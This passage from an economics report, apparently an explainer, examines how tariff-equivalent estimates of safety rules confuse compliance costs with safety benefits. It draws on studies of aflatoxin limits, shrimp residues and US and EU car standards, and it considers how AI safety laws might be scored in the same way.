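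They also estimated the reduction for each kind of clause in the agreements.

| What the governments agreed to do | Reduction in the tariff equivalent |
|---|---|
| Accept each other's tests and certificates | 23.6% |
| Make their rules transparent | 19.1% |
| Adopt the same rules | 18.0% |
| Adopt the same testing procedures | 17.2% |
| Accept each other's rules | 7.7% |

When countries accepted each other's tests, costs fell more than when they adopted the same rules, although accepting tests leaves both countries' rules as strict as before. Cadot and Gourdon illustrate the possible savings with rice exporters in Myanmar, who paid private laboratories $500 to $1,000 per sample and had to test one sample for every two containers. Testing could cost up to 9 per cent of the rice's export price, compared with an export tax of slightly over 2 per cent.

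The ranking is less certain than the precise estimates make it look. The 58 agreements with provisions on technical regulations averaged slightly more than two of these clauses each, so it is hard to separate the effect of one clause from another's. Cadot and Gourdon had only one year of data on rules, so they compared different pairs of countries instead of following the same pair before and after an agreement. Governments that already trust each other's laboratories may be more likely to agree to accept their test results. Cadot and Gourdon also point out that the lower prices could reflect less protectionism or weaker home bias instead of lower compliance costs.

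Their averages also depend on how they treated unusual estimates. Only about 40 per cent were statistically significant, and 20 per cent were above 100 per cent or below −100 per cent. They discarded the negative estimates and compressed the large ones with the hyperbolic tangent, a function that never exceeds 100 per cent. They say that it leaves values up to 70 or 80 per cent roughly unchanged, but in its plain form it turns 80 per cent into 66. The gap between 2.8 and 2.2 per cent is small enough that other reasonable choices might have changed it noticeably.

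Agreements to align rules can also hurt countries outside them. UNCTAD summarises a study by Chen and Mattoo (2008) of manufacturing trade between 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. When members of a trade agreement harmonised their rules, they traded more with each other but imported less from outsiders. Mutual recognition increased imports from outsiders as well, unless the agreement had rules of origin, which limit its benefits to goods made in the member countries. With such rules, members traded more with each other at outsiders' expense, and poorer outsiders lost the most trade.

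The effect of harmonisation on trade also depends on whose rule the countries adopt. UNCTAD describes a study by Disdier and colleagues (2015) of 43 agreements between rich and developing countries. Harmonisation increased developing countries' exports to their rich partners when it used international standards, and reduced them when it used the rich partners' stricter standards. It also reduced trade among developing countries, probably because meeting the new standards made their products too expensive for each other's customers. The formula for regulatory distance would give all of these agreements the same value, because the distance falls to zero whichever rule the countries adopt.

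### Where AI rules would fit

Neither of the digital trade databases appears to score AI safety laws yet. The OECD's 2026 review discusses data transfers, telecommunications and online payments, but not AI laws. Ferracane and colleagues' figures describe the rules of 2023, before the EU, California or New York laws applied. One of their indicators covers laws that make companies disclose source code, so an AI law that gave inspectors access to a developer's code could enter the database.

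A simple count of rules puts the regulatory distance between the California and New York laws at 0.4, because they differ on two rules out of five. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, publish reports on their models and report serious incidents. Only New York also requires a disclosure statement and a contribution to the scheme's running costs. The calculation counts incident reporting as a shared rule, so it gives no weight to New York's shorter deadline or to the friction of reporting the same incident to two different offices.

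Researchers adding AI laws to the Digital Trade Integration database would have to decide how to classify each rule. A ban on foreign ownership of data centres would clearly count as a restriction. A compulsory safety test for powerful models would also count as a restriction if the researchers thought it unusually distorting. If it treated everyone alike and distorted little, it might not count at all. If they decided that it built trust, it would count as an enabling policy, and every country without such a test might then be recorded as having a restriction.

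## Can an estimate separate a safety benefit from a cost?

Researchers who score digital trade rules have to judge whether a compulsory safety test restricts trade or builds trust, because changes in price and trade have several causes at once. Suppose a new rule raises a product's price by 5 per cent, and imports fall by 4 per cent. The price may have risen because suppliers now make a safer product, because they fill in more forms, or for both reasons. Imports fell because of the higher price, but they might have fallen further if the rule had not reassured some buyers.

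Economists say that data identify a quantity when only one value of it fits what they observe. Let s be the cost of making the product safer and f the friction, both as percentages of the old price. Let d be the percentage by which the rule raises demand at any given price, and suppose the demand elasticity is 2. If suppliers pass on the whole cost, then for small changes:

change in price = s + f

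change in quantity = d − 2 × (s + f)

An economist who observes both changes can work out that s + f is 5 and d is 6, but not how the 5 is divided between s and f. An economist who observes only the quantity has one equation with three unknowns. The usual solution is to assume that d is zero, which here gives a tariff equivalent of 2 per cent instead of 5. Neither equation includes the harm that the rule prevents, and d reflects that harm only as far as buyers respond to it.

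### Letting rules raise trade

Kee and colleagues set up their regression so that a rule could never appear to increase trade. Beghin, Disdier and Marette (2014), in *Trade Restrictiveness Indices in Presence of Externalities*, used the same database without that restriction, so a rule could have a negative tariff equivalent, like a subsidy. The only limit was −100 per cent, because a price can't fall below zero. They included only technical regulations, which might reassure buyers, and left out quotas and price controls.

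Technical regulations applied to 12 per cent of product lines in the 93 importing countries. About 39 per cent of those lines had a negative tariff equivalent, and the averages fell sharply.

| Average | If rules can only reduce trade | If rules can also raise trade |
|---|---|---|
| All product lines | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Lines with a technical regulation | 72.9% | 36.2% |
| Prepared food, drink and tobacco with a technical regulation | 60.8% | 4.9% |
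| Single tariff with the same effect on a country's imports as its tariffs, farm subsidies and technical regulations together | 15.8% | 5.7% |

Tariffs alone gave 8.1 per cent on the measure in the last row. If the 5.7 per cent is right, technical regulations encouraged imports enough to offset part of the average country's tariffs. Only 28 of the 93 countries looked more restrictive when Beghin and colleagues counted subsidies and regulations as well as tariffs.

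The individual estimates are less believable than the averages. The 36.2 per cent combines rules that reduced trade, with an average tariff equivalent of 113 per cent, and rules that raised it, with an average of −86 per cent. At −86 per cent, imports grew as much as they would have if the price had dropped from 100 to 14. Few safety rules could reassure buyers that much. Each country either has a rule on a product or doesn't, so the estimate may reflect other differences between the countries that regulate and those that don't. Random error would also produce negative estimates for rules that had no effect. When Beghin and colleagues kept only the statistically significant estimates, the 5.7 per cent rose to 7.3 and the 15.8 per cent fell to 14.0.

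The share of negative estimates is also unstable. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper put it at half, but more recent work suggests that it is much smaller. Artuso, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the trade impact of SPS and TBTs with product-level structural gravity*, estimated how food safety rules and technical regulations affected trade in more than 5,000 products between 1996 and 2019, correcting for governments' tendency to adopt rules in response to trade. Their counts add up to 4,588 products with a statistically significant effect, and the rules raised trade in only 531 of them, about 12 per cent.

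The two studies disagree most about food. Beghin and colleagues found a negative tariff equivalent for 56 per cent of the regulated lines in prepared food, drink and tobacco. Artuso and colleagues found that rules raised trade for 11 (6 per cent) of the 186 food and drink products with a significant effect. The counts are not strictly comparable, because Beghin and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each importing country and included the insignificant ones. But Artuso and colleagues had 24 years of data rather than a single snapshot, so their smaller share is probably closer to the truth.

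Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give only a rule's net effect on imports, as Beghin and colleagues acknowledge. A tariff equivalent of zero could mean that the rule's cost and reassurance cancel out, as in the software example, or that nobody enforces the rule. Beghin and colleagues also point out that a rule may reduce a real harm without changing demand for the product. Their estimates would not distinguish that rule from a protectionist measure.

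### Estimating prices and quantities together

To separate cost from demand, economists need to observe both price and quantity. Xiong and Beghin (2013), in *Disentangling demand-enhancing and trade-cost effects of maximum residue regulations*, built a gravity model that estimates a rule's effect on buyers' demand separately from its effect on foreign suppliers. They applied it to the limits that rich countries set on pesticide residues in plant products. The limits raised import demand but also hindered foreign suppliers, especially those in poorer countries.

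Gourdon, Cadot and van Tongeren (2018), in *Estimating Ad-Valorem Equivalent of Non-Tariff Measures*, used a similar model for about 5,000 products and more than 80 countries. A single equation could not separate the cost of complying from the reassurance to buyers, because one variable, the number of rules on a product, stands for both. They therefore estimated one equation for prices and another for quantities. They measured price as the value of each trade flow at the border divided by its quantity. As in other price-based studies, they needed no elasticity to get a tariff equivalent from the price equation. They used Poisson estimation for the quantity equation.

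The price equation isolates the cost only if the importing country is too small to affect the world price. Extra demand then changes how much the country imports but not what it pays, so any rise in price must come from the cost of complying. Gourdon and colleagues warn that this small-country assumption is unlikely to hold for the United States and the European Union. They also assume that suppliers pass on the whole cost.

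The table gives their interpretation of each combination of price and quantity, followed by other causes that would produce the same result.

| Price | Quantity imported | Interpretation by Gourdon and colleagues | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The cost of complying outweighs any gain in demand | The rule prevents harm that buyers don't notice or don't suffer |
| Rises | Rises | The gain in demand outweighs the cost | Domestic suppliers find the rule harder to meet than foreign ones do |
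| Rises | Stays the same | The gain in demand exactly offsets the cost | The same, to a smaller degree |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The rule has no effect | Suppliers already met the rule, or they absorb its cost |

Quotas and similar restrictions raised prices and cut quantities, as theory predicts. Food safety rules and technical regulations also raised prices, but the quantity imported was higher with the rules than without them in about half of the combinations of country and sector. This happened especially often with food safety rules. An economist with only the trade figures would have given many of these rules a negative tariff equivalent and missed the cost.

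Gourdon and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise in food trade. When they present the results, they attribute it to rules that correct market failures, such as buyers' inability to tell safe food from unsafe food. In their summary, they say the likely explanation is that the trading countries already had similar rules. The rise would be evidence of a safety benefit only if it came from reassured buyers. If exporters from similar countries sell more because the rule costs them less than it costs their rivals, trade can grow without anyone being safer. Gourdon and colleagues recommend further study of these cases.

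Imports can also grow because domestic production shrinks, as *Agricultural Trade Costs* explains. Suppose buyers take 100 units at a price of 100, with 60 coming from domestic producers and 40 from abroad. A rule raises the price to 105, so buyers take only 90. Domestic producers struggle to meet the rule and now supply only 40, so imports rise to 50. Price and imports have both risen, which matches the pattern for reassured buyers in the table, but demand hasn't changed. Beghin and colleagues give the real example of rich countries' demands for low-carbon biofuel, which favour imports from Brazil because suppliers there can meet them more cheaply.

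A tariff equivalent based on prices does not separate safety spending from friction. Gourdon and colleagues say that a high figure does not necessarily mean that a rule distorts the market badly. It may mean that suppliers had to change their products a great deal, which suggests that the products were far from safe. The measures on live animals had a combined tariff equivalent of 20.3 per cent, and those on fats and oils 20.0 per cent. Gourdon and colleagues regard the first figure as a sign of serious hazards to consumers, but suspect that the second partly reflects government interference in some countries. The estimates are almost identical, so the researchers must have used other knowledge to interpret them, and they call the evidence for fats and oils anecdotal.

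The same rule can also have different tariff equivalents in different countries. If two EU members apply identical food safety rules, the one that buys more from countries with poor laboratories and inspection will have the higher tariff equivalent, because its suppliers have to change more. Its consumers may also gain more from the rule, since they would otherwise eat riskier food. Gourdon and colleagues therefore say that nobody should use their country averages as a ranking.

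### Harm that buyers don't suffer or notice

Demand responds to a safety rule only if buyers would otherwise suffer the harm and know about it. Gourdon and colleagues mention two-stroke motorcycles, whose toxic smoke damages the health of people in cities. Restricting imports of them is a non-tariff measure that may have a high tariff equivalent. Most people who breathe the smoke are not buying a motorcycle, so the cleaner air does not show up as extra demand. Gourdon and colleagues write that treating the tariff equivalent as a measure of distortion would be "severely misleading".

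A small example shows how much an estimate can miss. Suppose a country imports all its supplies of a product at a world price of 40. Buyers demand 100 units minus the price, so they buy 60. Each unit does 10 of harm to people who didn't buy it. Buyers' surplus, the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay, is 60 × 60 ÷ 2 = 1,800. The total harm is 60 × 10 = 600, which leaves the country a net benefit of 1,200.

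Rule A makes suppliers redesign the product, which adds 6 to the cost of each unit and cuts the harm from 10 to 3. Rule B makes suppliers spend the same 6 on paperwork, which leaves the harm at 10.

| | Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Harm to others | Tariff revenue | Total | Tariff equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 | none |
| Rule A | 46 | 54 | 1,458 | 162 | 0 | 1,296 | 15% |
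| Rule B | 46 | 54 | 1,458 | 540 | 0 | 918 | 15% |
| Rule A without 2 of friction | 44 | 56 | 1,568 | 168 | 0 | 1,400 | 10% |
| A real 15% tariff | 46 | 54 | 1,458 | 540 | 324 | 1,242 | 15% |

Rule A leaves the country 96 better off than having no rule, and rule B leaves it 282 worse off. Both rules have a tariff equivalent of 15 per cent by any method, because price and quantity are the same under each. Observing both price and quantity, as Gourdon and colleagues do, doesn't distinguish the rules, because the price rises and the quantity falls in each case, so both rules get the same interpretation in their table.

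If friction, such as a repeated test, accounts for 2 of the 6 that rule A costs, removing only the friction would raise the total from 1,296 to 1,400. Abolishing the whole rule would lower the total to 1,200. A negotiator who knows only that the rule is equivalent to a 15 per cent tariff can't tell how much of the rule to cut.

The real tariff does better than rule B because the government collects 324 and can spend it, whereas the money spent on paperwork is gone. It also does slightly better than no rule because buyers take six fewer units of a harmful product, a benefit that a tariff on a harmless product would not have. A tariff and a rule with the same tariff equivalent can therefore have quite different effects on a country's welfare, even when the rule does nothing for safety.

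Price and quantity together would distinguish rule A from rule B if the harm fell on buyers who knew about it. Each unit would then be worth 10 less to its buyer, so they would buy only 50 units at the price of 40. Rule A would raise the price to 46 but cut the harm to 3, so sales would rise to 51. Under rule B, sales would fall to 44. The quantity-based tariff equivalent would be −2.5 per cent for rule A and 15 per cent for rule B, while the price-based figure would be 15 per cent for both.

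If the harm fell on buyers who did not know about it, sales would fall from 60 to 54 under either rule, as they do when it falls on strangers. *Agricultural Trade Costs* points out that demand shifts only if consumers know about the standard. Buyers can easily notice some improvements, but few can see how many tests a factory has run.

A warning label tells buyers about a hazard without removing it, and the better it works, the larger the trade barrier it can appear to be. Suppose the government requires a label that costs almost nothing. Buyers learn that the product does them 10 of harm per unit, so they cut their purchases from 60 to 50. Imports fall as much as they would under a 25 per cent tariff, though the price hasn't changed. But the buyers are better off, because they no longer buy the 10 units that did them more harm than good. After subtracting the price and the harm, the 60 units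 were worth 1,200 to them, and the 50 are worth 1,250.

Labels seem to raise food trade more often than they reduce it. Gourdon, Stone and van Tongeren (2020), in *Non-tariff measures in agriculture*, estimated the effects of 58 kinds of food safety and technical rules on prices and quantities. Technical measures could raise import prices by nearly 15 per cent, mostly because of restrictions and special authorisations, such as compulsory registration. Requirements to prove compliance also tended to raise costs significantly. Labelling and packaging rules increased trade and added relatively little cost.

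That pattern fits the idea that buyers reward what they can see, but it doesn't show that labels prevent more harm than registration. A registration scheme that keeps a dangerous pesticide off the market may save many lives, yet buyers may never learn that the scheme exists. Anyone who used these results to choose between rules would favour the ones that buyers notice.

### Adding the benefits separately

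Economists who use tariff equivalents can reply that these estimates are meant to measure only a trade cost, and that someone else can measure the safety benefit and subtract one from the other. UNCTAD divides the work this way in its guide, which leaves the effects on consumers, producers and others to a separate welfare analysis.

The reply is right about the arithmetic. In the example, an economist who knows the demand curve and the 15 per cent can work out that buyers lose 342 under either rule, since their surplus falls from 1,800 to 1,458. A health economist then finds that harm falls by 438 under rule A and by 60 under rule B, where it falls only because people buy less. Rule A therefore produces a net gain of 96 and rule B a net loss of 282.

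The tariff equivalent can also fill a gap in ordinary cost-benefit studies. According to Gourdon and colleagues, regulators rarely consider trade costs systematically when they assess a proposed rule. A government may therefore choose a design that costs foreign suppliers much more than an equally safe alternative. Comparing tariff equivalents would help it choose, provided it already knows that the two designs are equally safe. Gourdon and colleagues say the purpose of such estimates is to find out whether a less restrictive rule could achieve the same aim.

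Combining the two studies requires a tariff equivalent based on prices, because one based on quantities already includes whatever benefit the buyers noticed. When informed buyers bore the harm, for example, rule A's quantity-based figure was −2.5 per cent, which accounts for their entire gain of about 50. A health economist who then added the 7 of harm prevented on each of the 51 units would count 357 of benefit twice. If the harm fell partly on buyers and partly on strangers, the economist would have to add only the strangers' share, and would need to know how much the buyers had understood.

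The main weakness of the reply is that most people who use the figures never do the second study. UNCTAD describes many estimates of the effects of rules as "mercantilist in nature", because economists assume that rules reduce trade and then measure the loss. Cadot and Gourdon's figures for poor Kenyan households, for instance, leave out the illness that the rules prevented.

The OECD's *Scenario 3* (2019), a brief for policymakers, is more careful. It draws on the estimates by Gourdon and colleagues and says that governments should not eliminate non-tariff measures as they would tariffs, because many of these measures serve useful purposes. It therefore simulates a cut only in "unnecessary" costs, those that arise because countries regulate the same thing differently. If the G20 economies made this cut, their imports would grow by 5.5 per cent and household income would rise by an average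 of $450 per worker, compared with $185 from cutting tariffs.

The brief puts no value on safety, which would be reasonable if the cut removed only friction. The OECD did not measure how much of the cost was friction. It assumed that the differences between countries were "actionable", as Carr and colleagues criticise such studies for doing. Governments can remove a difference by accepting each other's tests, by both adopting the stricter rule or by both adopting the weaker one, and the simulation does not distinguish between these.

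Suppose governments cut 2 from the cost of rule A. Buyers' surplus rises by 110, from 1,458 to 1,568, whatever the 2 paid for. If it paid for a repeated test, the country gains 104 after subtracting the harm from two extra sales. If it paid for part of the redesign, and harm goes back up from 3 to 6 per unit, surplus minus harm falls from 1,296 to 1,232. A simulation that counts only cheaper imports would show a gain of 110 in both cases.

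Artuso and colleagues say that governments can use their estimates in regulatory impact assessments, the studies that officials write before adopting a rule, but that the estimates do not evaluate improvements in health, safety or the environment. Officials would therefore have a figure for the cost to trade but would still need other sources to find out how much harm the rule prevents. For most of the 5,000 products, nobody has published an estimate of the harm prevented alongside the tariff equivalent.

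## What did studies find when they counted safety as well as trade?

Limits on aflatoxin are among the few rules for which economists have published estimates of both the trade lost and the harm prevented. Aflatoxins are poisons that moulds produce on groundnuts, maize and other crops, and they can cause liver cancer. Until 2002 each EU country set its own limit for aflatoxin B1, the most toxic type, and for edible groundnuts these limits ranged from 1 to 25 parts per billion (ppb). The EU then adopted a single B1 limit of 2 ppb for cereals, nuts and dried fruit sold ready to eat. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, allows 15 ppb of all aflatoxins together, which economists treat as about 9 ppb of B1.

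In *A race to the top?*, a World Bank working paper, Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001) estimated that, compared with the Codex limit, the new limit would reduce nine African countries' exports to Europe by 64 per cent, or $670 million, and prevent about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people. The EU had about 375 million inhabitants at the time, so that is roughly one death every two years. Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, described the benefit in the same terms in a passage quoted by the food safety researcher Felicia Wu (2024), and added, "Surely a more reasonable balance can be found."

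### What the $670 million compares

Norbert Wilson's *A review of empirical studies of the trade and economic effects* explains how Otsuki and his co-authors (one of them a different Wilson) reached their figure. They used a gravity model of African exports to 15 European countries from 1989 to 1998, which related the value of trade to incomes, distance, colonial ties and the importing country's limit for B1. *Balancing Risk Reduction and Benefits from Trade in Setting Standards* (Wilson and Otsuki, 2003) reports that a limit 1 per cent lower was associated with 1.1 per cent less trade in cereals and 0.43 per cent less in dried fruit and nuts. The team then applied these elasticities to 1998 trade. The table shows the resulting totals, calculated from Norbert Wilson's figures.

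| Exports to Europe, $ million | Actual, 1998 | Simulated, EU limit | Simulated, Codex limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals | 298 | 121 | 500 |
| Nuts and dried fruit | 472 | 252 | 538 |
| Total | 770 | 373 | 1,038 |

The $670 million is the difference between the last two columns, both of which show hypothetical trade. The EU limit would have cut exports by about $400 million from what Africa actually sold. Africa might have gained the other $270 million or so if Europe had relaxed its rules to the Codex level. Annan described the full amount as a yearly cost of the EU regulation.

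Even the $400 million overstates the income exporters would have lost, because it measures lost revenue. A trader whose groundnuts fail the European limit can sell them in a country with a looser one, probably for less. Norbert Wilson points out that the gravity model ignores such sales. Otsuki and his co-authors acknowledged that the model also lacks the supply and demand curves needed to work out who gains and who loses.

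### How many deaths a stricter limit prevents

The figure for deaths came from separate evidence, a risk assessment by a joint committee of two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Henry, Bosch and colleagues drafted it in *Aflatoxins* (1998). The committee needed to know how much aflatoxin people eat and how many cancers a given dose causes.

For the first, it multiplied the amount of each food in a typical diet by the contamination found in samples. Europeans ate about 5 grams of groundnuts a day, which gave them 65 nanograms of aflatoxin at the average contamination of 13 ppb. If inspectors removed every sample above 20 ppb, the daily dose would fall to 5 nanograms. Halving the limit to 10 ppb would lower it only to 4.5 nanograms. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from having a limit that catches the worst batches.

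The second quantity is much less certain. The studies of people came from places where aflatoxin and hepatitis B are both common. Hepatitis B itself causes liver cancer, and it appears to make aflatoxin more dangerous. The committee did not know whether the same relationship held where both are rare, as in most of Europe. It also thought its estimates of aflatoxin's potency were too high, partly because it had used only studies that found a link with cancer.

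*Global Trade and Food Safety* (Wilson and Otsuki 2001) reports this assessment's estimate that lowering a limit from 20 to 10 ppb would prevent two deaths a year per billion people. The committee's scenarios stopped at 10 ppb, so any figure for the EU's lower limit requires some extrapolation. The published figures also disagree. Norbert Wilson gives 2.3 deaths per billion, instead of 1.4, for the move from the Codex limit to the EU's, and 0.9 for the move from Europe's existing limits. Since 1.4 and 0.9 add up to 2.3, someone may have confused the steps. By either figure, the rule would prevent fewer than one death a year in the EU.

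This counts only Europeans. If groundnuts that Europe rejects are sold where hepatitis B is common, the stricter limit could cause deaths there, which nobody has compared with the number it prevents.

### Whether the trade was lost

UNCTAD warns that Otsuki and colleagues left out tariffs, which could bias their estimate. The omission matters little for groundnuts. Xiong and Beghin (2010), in *Aflatoxin Redux*, found that the EU charged African countries no tariff on groundnuts from 1995, and found no recorded rate above 5 per cent before then.

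They raised a more serious problem with a companion study, in which Otsuki and his co-authors had applied the same approach to groundnuts alone. The only survey of national limits dated from 1995, so each country had the same limit in every year of the data. The model therefore could not include importer effects, which would have absorbed the effect of the limit. Austria, for instance, had a limit of 1 ppb. If Austrians bought few African groundnuts for some other reason, this would have appeared in the results as an effect of the limit.

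Xiong and Beghin obtained the original data and extended them to 2006, four years after the EU changed the limits. Because the limits in the extended data varied over time, they could estimate the model with and without importer effects. A positive number in the table means a stricter limit went with less trade.

| Effect on trade of a limit 1% higher | Without importer effects | With importer effects |
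|---|---|---|
| Edible groundnuts | 0.98% | −0.59% |
| Groundnut oil | 0.90% | 1.34% |
| Shelled groundnuts for processing | 0.28% | 0.14% |

Without importer effects, the limit significantly reduced trade in edible groundnuts and oil, much as Otsuki and colleagues had found. With importer effects, none of the three estimates was statistically significant. Xiong and Beghin then tried other methods, including some that allowed for pairs of countries with no trade, which made up 88 per cent of the records for edible groundnuts. The limit significantly reduced trade in only four of their 36 estimates, all for groundnut oil, and increased it in two. The published version, *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (Xiong and Beghin, 2012), reached the same conclusion.

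This is good evidence that the original estimate was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the true effect is zero. The estimate for groundnut oil rose when importer effects were added, and it was insignificant only because of its margin of error. The same regressions implied that a 1 per cent rise in a European country's income cut its imports of edible groundnuts by 6.6 per cent, which is hard to believe. The retest covered only groundnuts. Norbert Wilson describes the $670 million study as including importer effects, so the criticism may apply to it only in part.

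Xiong and Beghin favour the explanation that African farms and storage, rather than European rules, held exports back. Countries that supplied 10 per cent more groundnuts exported about 5 per cent more of the edible kind to Europe. They also cite reports of shipments so contaminated that they broke even the looser Codex limit, so the stricter EU limit made no difference to them. Xiong and Beghin call the alternative, that European buyers' trust in the safer nuts exactly offset the cost of the stricter limit, "a bit farfetched".

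Tests of the nuts themselves provide another check on the trade predictions. According to a summary by GreenFacts, a later assessment by the same UN committee found that a limit of 4 ppb for all aflatoxins, the EU's level for ready-to-eat nuts, would reject about 20 per cent of the peanuts on the world market. The Codex limit of 15 ppb would reject about 10 per cent. Moving from the Codex limit to the EU limit would therefore cut the share that passes from 90 to 80 per cent, a fall of 11 per cent. The companion study had predicted that African groundnut exports would be 72 per cent above their 1998 level under the Codex limit and 36 per cent below it under the EU limit, a fall of 63 per cent from one to the other. African nuts may be more contaminated than average, and some exporters may give up when their risk of rejection doubles, but both effects would have to be large to close that gap.

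The committee also concluded that limits below 15 ppb would do little to reduce most people's exposure. Later evidence has therefore supported the estimate of a small health benefit better than the estimate of a large trade loss, which made the comparison famous.

### Shrimp and antibiotic residues

Even if both aflatoxin figures were right, one would be in dollars of exports and the other in deaths. Disdier and Marette (2010), in *The Combination of Gravity and Welfare Approaches for Evaluating Non-Tariff Measures*, put trade and harm into one calculation. They studied limits on antibiotic residues in shrimp and other crustaceans in the United States, the EU, Canada and Japan. They used a gravity model to estimate how much a stricter limit reduced imports, then combined it with a partial equilibrium model, which represents supply and demand in a single market, to work out the effect on welfare.

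A made-up market shows how the two parts fit together. Exporters sell 50 tonnes of shrimp at a price of 50, and each tonne does harm worth 20 that buyers don't notice. A gravity model estimates that a stricter limit cuts imports by 20 per cent, to 40 tonnes. If the number of tonnes buyers demand is 100 minus the price, the price must have risen to 60. If exporters' costs rise by 1 with each extra tonne, the limit must have added 20 to the cost of every tonne. The limit also removes the harm.

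| | Old limit | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' surplus | 1,250 | 800 |
| Harm to buyers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Importing country's total | 250 | 800 |
| Exporters' profit | 1,250 | 800 |
| Both countries together | 1,500 | 1,600 |

Imports fall by a fifth and exporters lose 450, but the two countries together are better off. The importing country gains from the stricter limit if the harm exceeds 9 per tonne, but the two countries together gain only if it exceeds 18. Between those figures, the exporters lose more than the importing country gains.

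Disdier and Marette found that the stricter limit reduced imports but in most cases increased welfare, both in the importing country and internationally. The international gain is the stronger result because it counts exporters' losses as well as consumers' gains. But as in the made-up market, shrimp farmers did not necessarily gain.

Beghin, Disdier and colleagues developed the approach further in *Welfare costs and benefits of non-tariff measures in trade* (2012), again using shrimp as the example. They found that a stricter standard could be better than the existing one both domestically and internationally. An earlier version, *Measuring costs and benefits of non-tariff measures in agri-food trade*, points out that in studies that count only lost trade, removing a rule always appears to increase welfare. When the model also includes the harm a rule is meant to prevent, the best level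 of regulation is often above zero.

### Cars built to two standards

American and European car rules differ in many details, so a carmaker that sells the same model in both markets has to engineer and test it twice. While negotiating a trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, the two governments considered accepting each other's rules. Freund and Oliver (2015), in *Gains from Harmonizing US and EU Auto Regulations under the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership*, estimated that removing the differences would increase trade in cars by at least 20 per cent. With a trade elasticity of 5, a 20 per cent increase is equivalent to removing a tariff of about 4 per cent.

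A trade estimate of this kind can't show whether accepting the other side's cars would lead to more deaths. To compare safety, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*, used detailed investigations of American and European crashes, which recorded how violent each collision was and what injuries doctors found. From these they built one model of the risk of serious injury or death in cars made to American rules and another for cars made to European rules.

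Americans and Europeans drive on different roads and have different kinds of crash, so the researchers could not simply compare injury rates. Instead, they applied both models to a set of American crashes and then to a set of European ones.

| Risk of serious injury or death | Cars built to US rules | Cars built to EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side crashes, American set | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front and side crashes, European set | 6.5% | 5.2% |
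| Rollovers, American set | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollovers, European set | 6.7% | 10.3% |

European cars were probably safer in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers, though the estimates have wide margins of error. One possible reason for the rollover result is that American rules include a roof strength test that EU rules lack.

The two standards therefore protect people differently, and neither is stricter in every respect. On the American figures, European cars would be safer overall only if rollovers made up less than about 17 per cent of crashes. If the United States accepted European cars as they are, it would probably have fewer serious injuries in ordinary collisions and more in rollovers. If both governments adopted the better rule for each kind of crash, carmakers would still save the cost of a second design, and cars might be safer in both markets. In either case,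 Freund and Oliver's 20 per cent would be a reasonable guide to the extra trade, but the effects on drivers would be quite different.

The crash models cover only people inside the cars. The EU also required carmakers to test how badly a car's front would injure a pedestrian, and the United States had no such rule at the time. A full comparison of the two standards would have to include pedestrian injuries.

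### When researchers count only the trade

Most estimates of food safety rules measure only the trade cost. In *New Estimates of the Ad-valorem Equivalent of SPS Measures*, Ning and Grant (2019) studied rules that exporting countries had complained about at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Sanitary and phytosanitary (SPS) measures is the WTO's term for measures that protect human, animal and plant health. The WTO's SPS committee records who raised each complaint, which products it concerns and whether the countries resolved it. Ning and Grant used 374 complaints from 1995 to 2016, of which 152 concerned animal health, 119 food safety and 87 plant health.

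In a gravity model, trade in the affected products was an estimated 68 per cent lower while a complaint was active. The average tariff equivalent was between 33 and 106 per cent, depending on the estimate. A 68 per cent fall in trade would be equivalent to a 33 per cent tariff with an elasticity of about 4, and to a 106 per cent tariff with an elasticity of about 1.6. The average tariff equivalent was 41 per cent for American rules, 76.4 per cent for the EU's and 130 per cent for China's.

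Ning and Grant used complaints to identify the rules that matter most to trade, out of more than 24,000 that governments have notified to the WTO. This suits that purpose, but the averages don't describe food safety rules in general, because exporters rarely complain about a rule that costs them nothing. Exporters may also complain more about some countries than others, so the figures for China and the United States don't show how restrictive the two countries' food rules are as a whole.

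The figures also can't show which complaints were justified. China's restrictions on poultry during outbreaks of avian influenza had a tariff equivalent of 120.3 per cent, and bans on pork containing any ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner, had one of 88.9 per cent. To find out whether either rule was worth its cost, researchers would need to know how likely imported poultry was to infect Chinese flocks, or what dose of ractopamine harms people, and the trade data contain neither. The figures for aflatoxin and cars came from studies of diet and cancer and from injuries matched to crashes. Weighing an AI rule in the same way would require some comparable record of harm.

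Wilson and Otsuki describe an older study, Calvin and Krissoff (1998), that compared prices to estimate the effect of Japan's plant health rules on American apples. The rules had a tariff equivalent of 27.2 per cent, on top of an actual tariff of 19.3 per cent. They also protected Japanese orchards from fire blight, a bacterial disease. An outbreak would have destroyed an estimated 26 per cent of the country's apples. Whether that protection justifies the cost depends on how likely imported apples are to start an outbreak. If an outbreak were certain each year, the rules would save about a quarter of the harvest. If the chance were one in a hundred, they would save about 0.26 per cent on average. The tariff equivalent would be 27.2 per cent in both cases.

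## Which tariff-like figures exist for AI rules, and what stands behind them?

Calvin and Krissoff compared apple prices in Japan and the United States. No economist appears to have made a similar comparison for an AI service under a safety law, or to have estimated how much trade such a law prevents. People who describe AI rules as tariffs rely instead on fines, compliance budgets and estimates for other policies.

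| Figure | Where the number comes from | Is it a tariff equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fines on US technology companies worth 19.5% of EU tariff revenue | One sum of public income divided by another | No |
| €31 billion over five years for the EU AI Act | A cost per system, scaled up to the whole economy | No |
| More than $100 million a year for the AI Act | A compliance cost in a submission to the US government | No |
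| 12–13% more trade with AI-related clauses in trade agreements | A gravity model | No, though an elasticity would convert it |
| 2% in the UK and 3% in France for digital services taxes | Tax law | Nearly, because each is already a percentage of revenue |

### The "de facto tariff"

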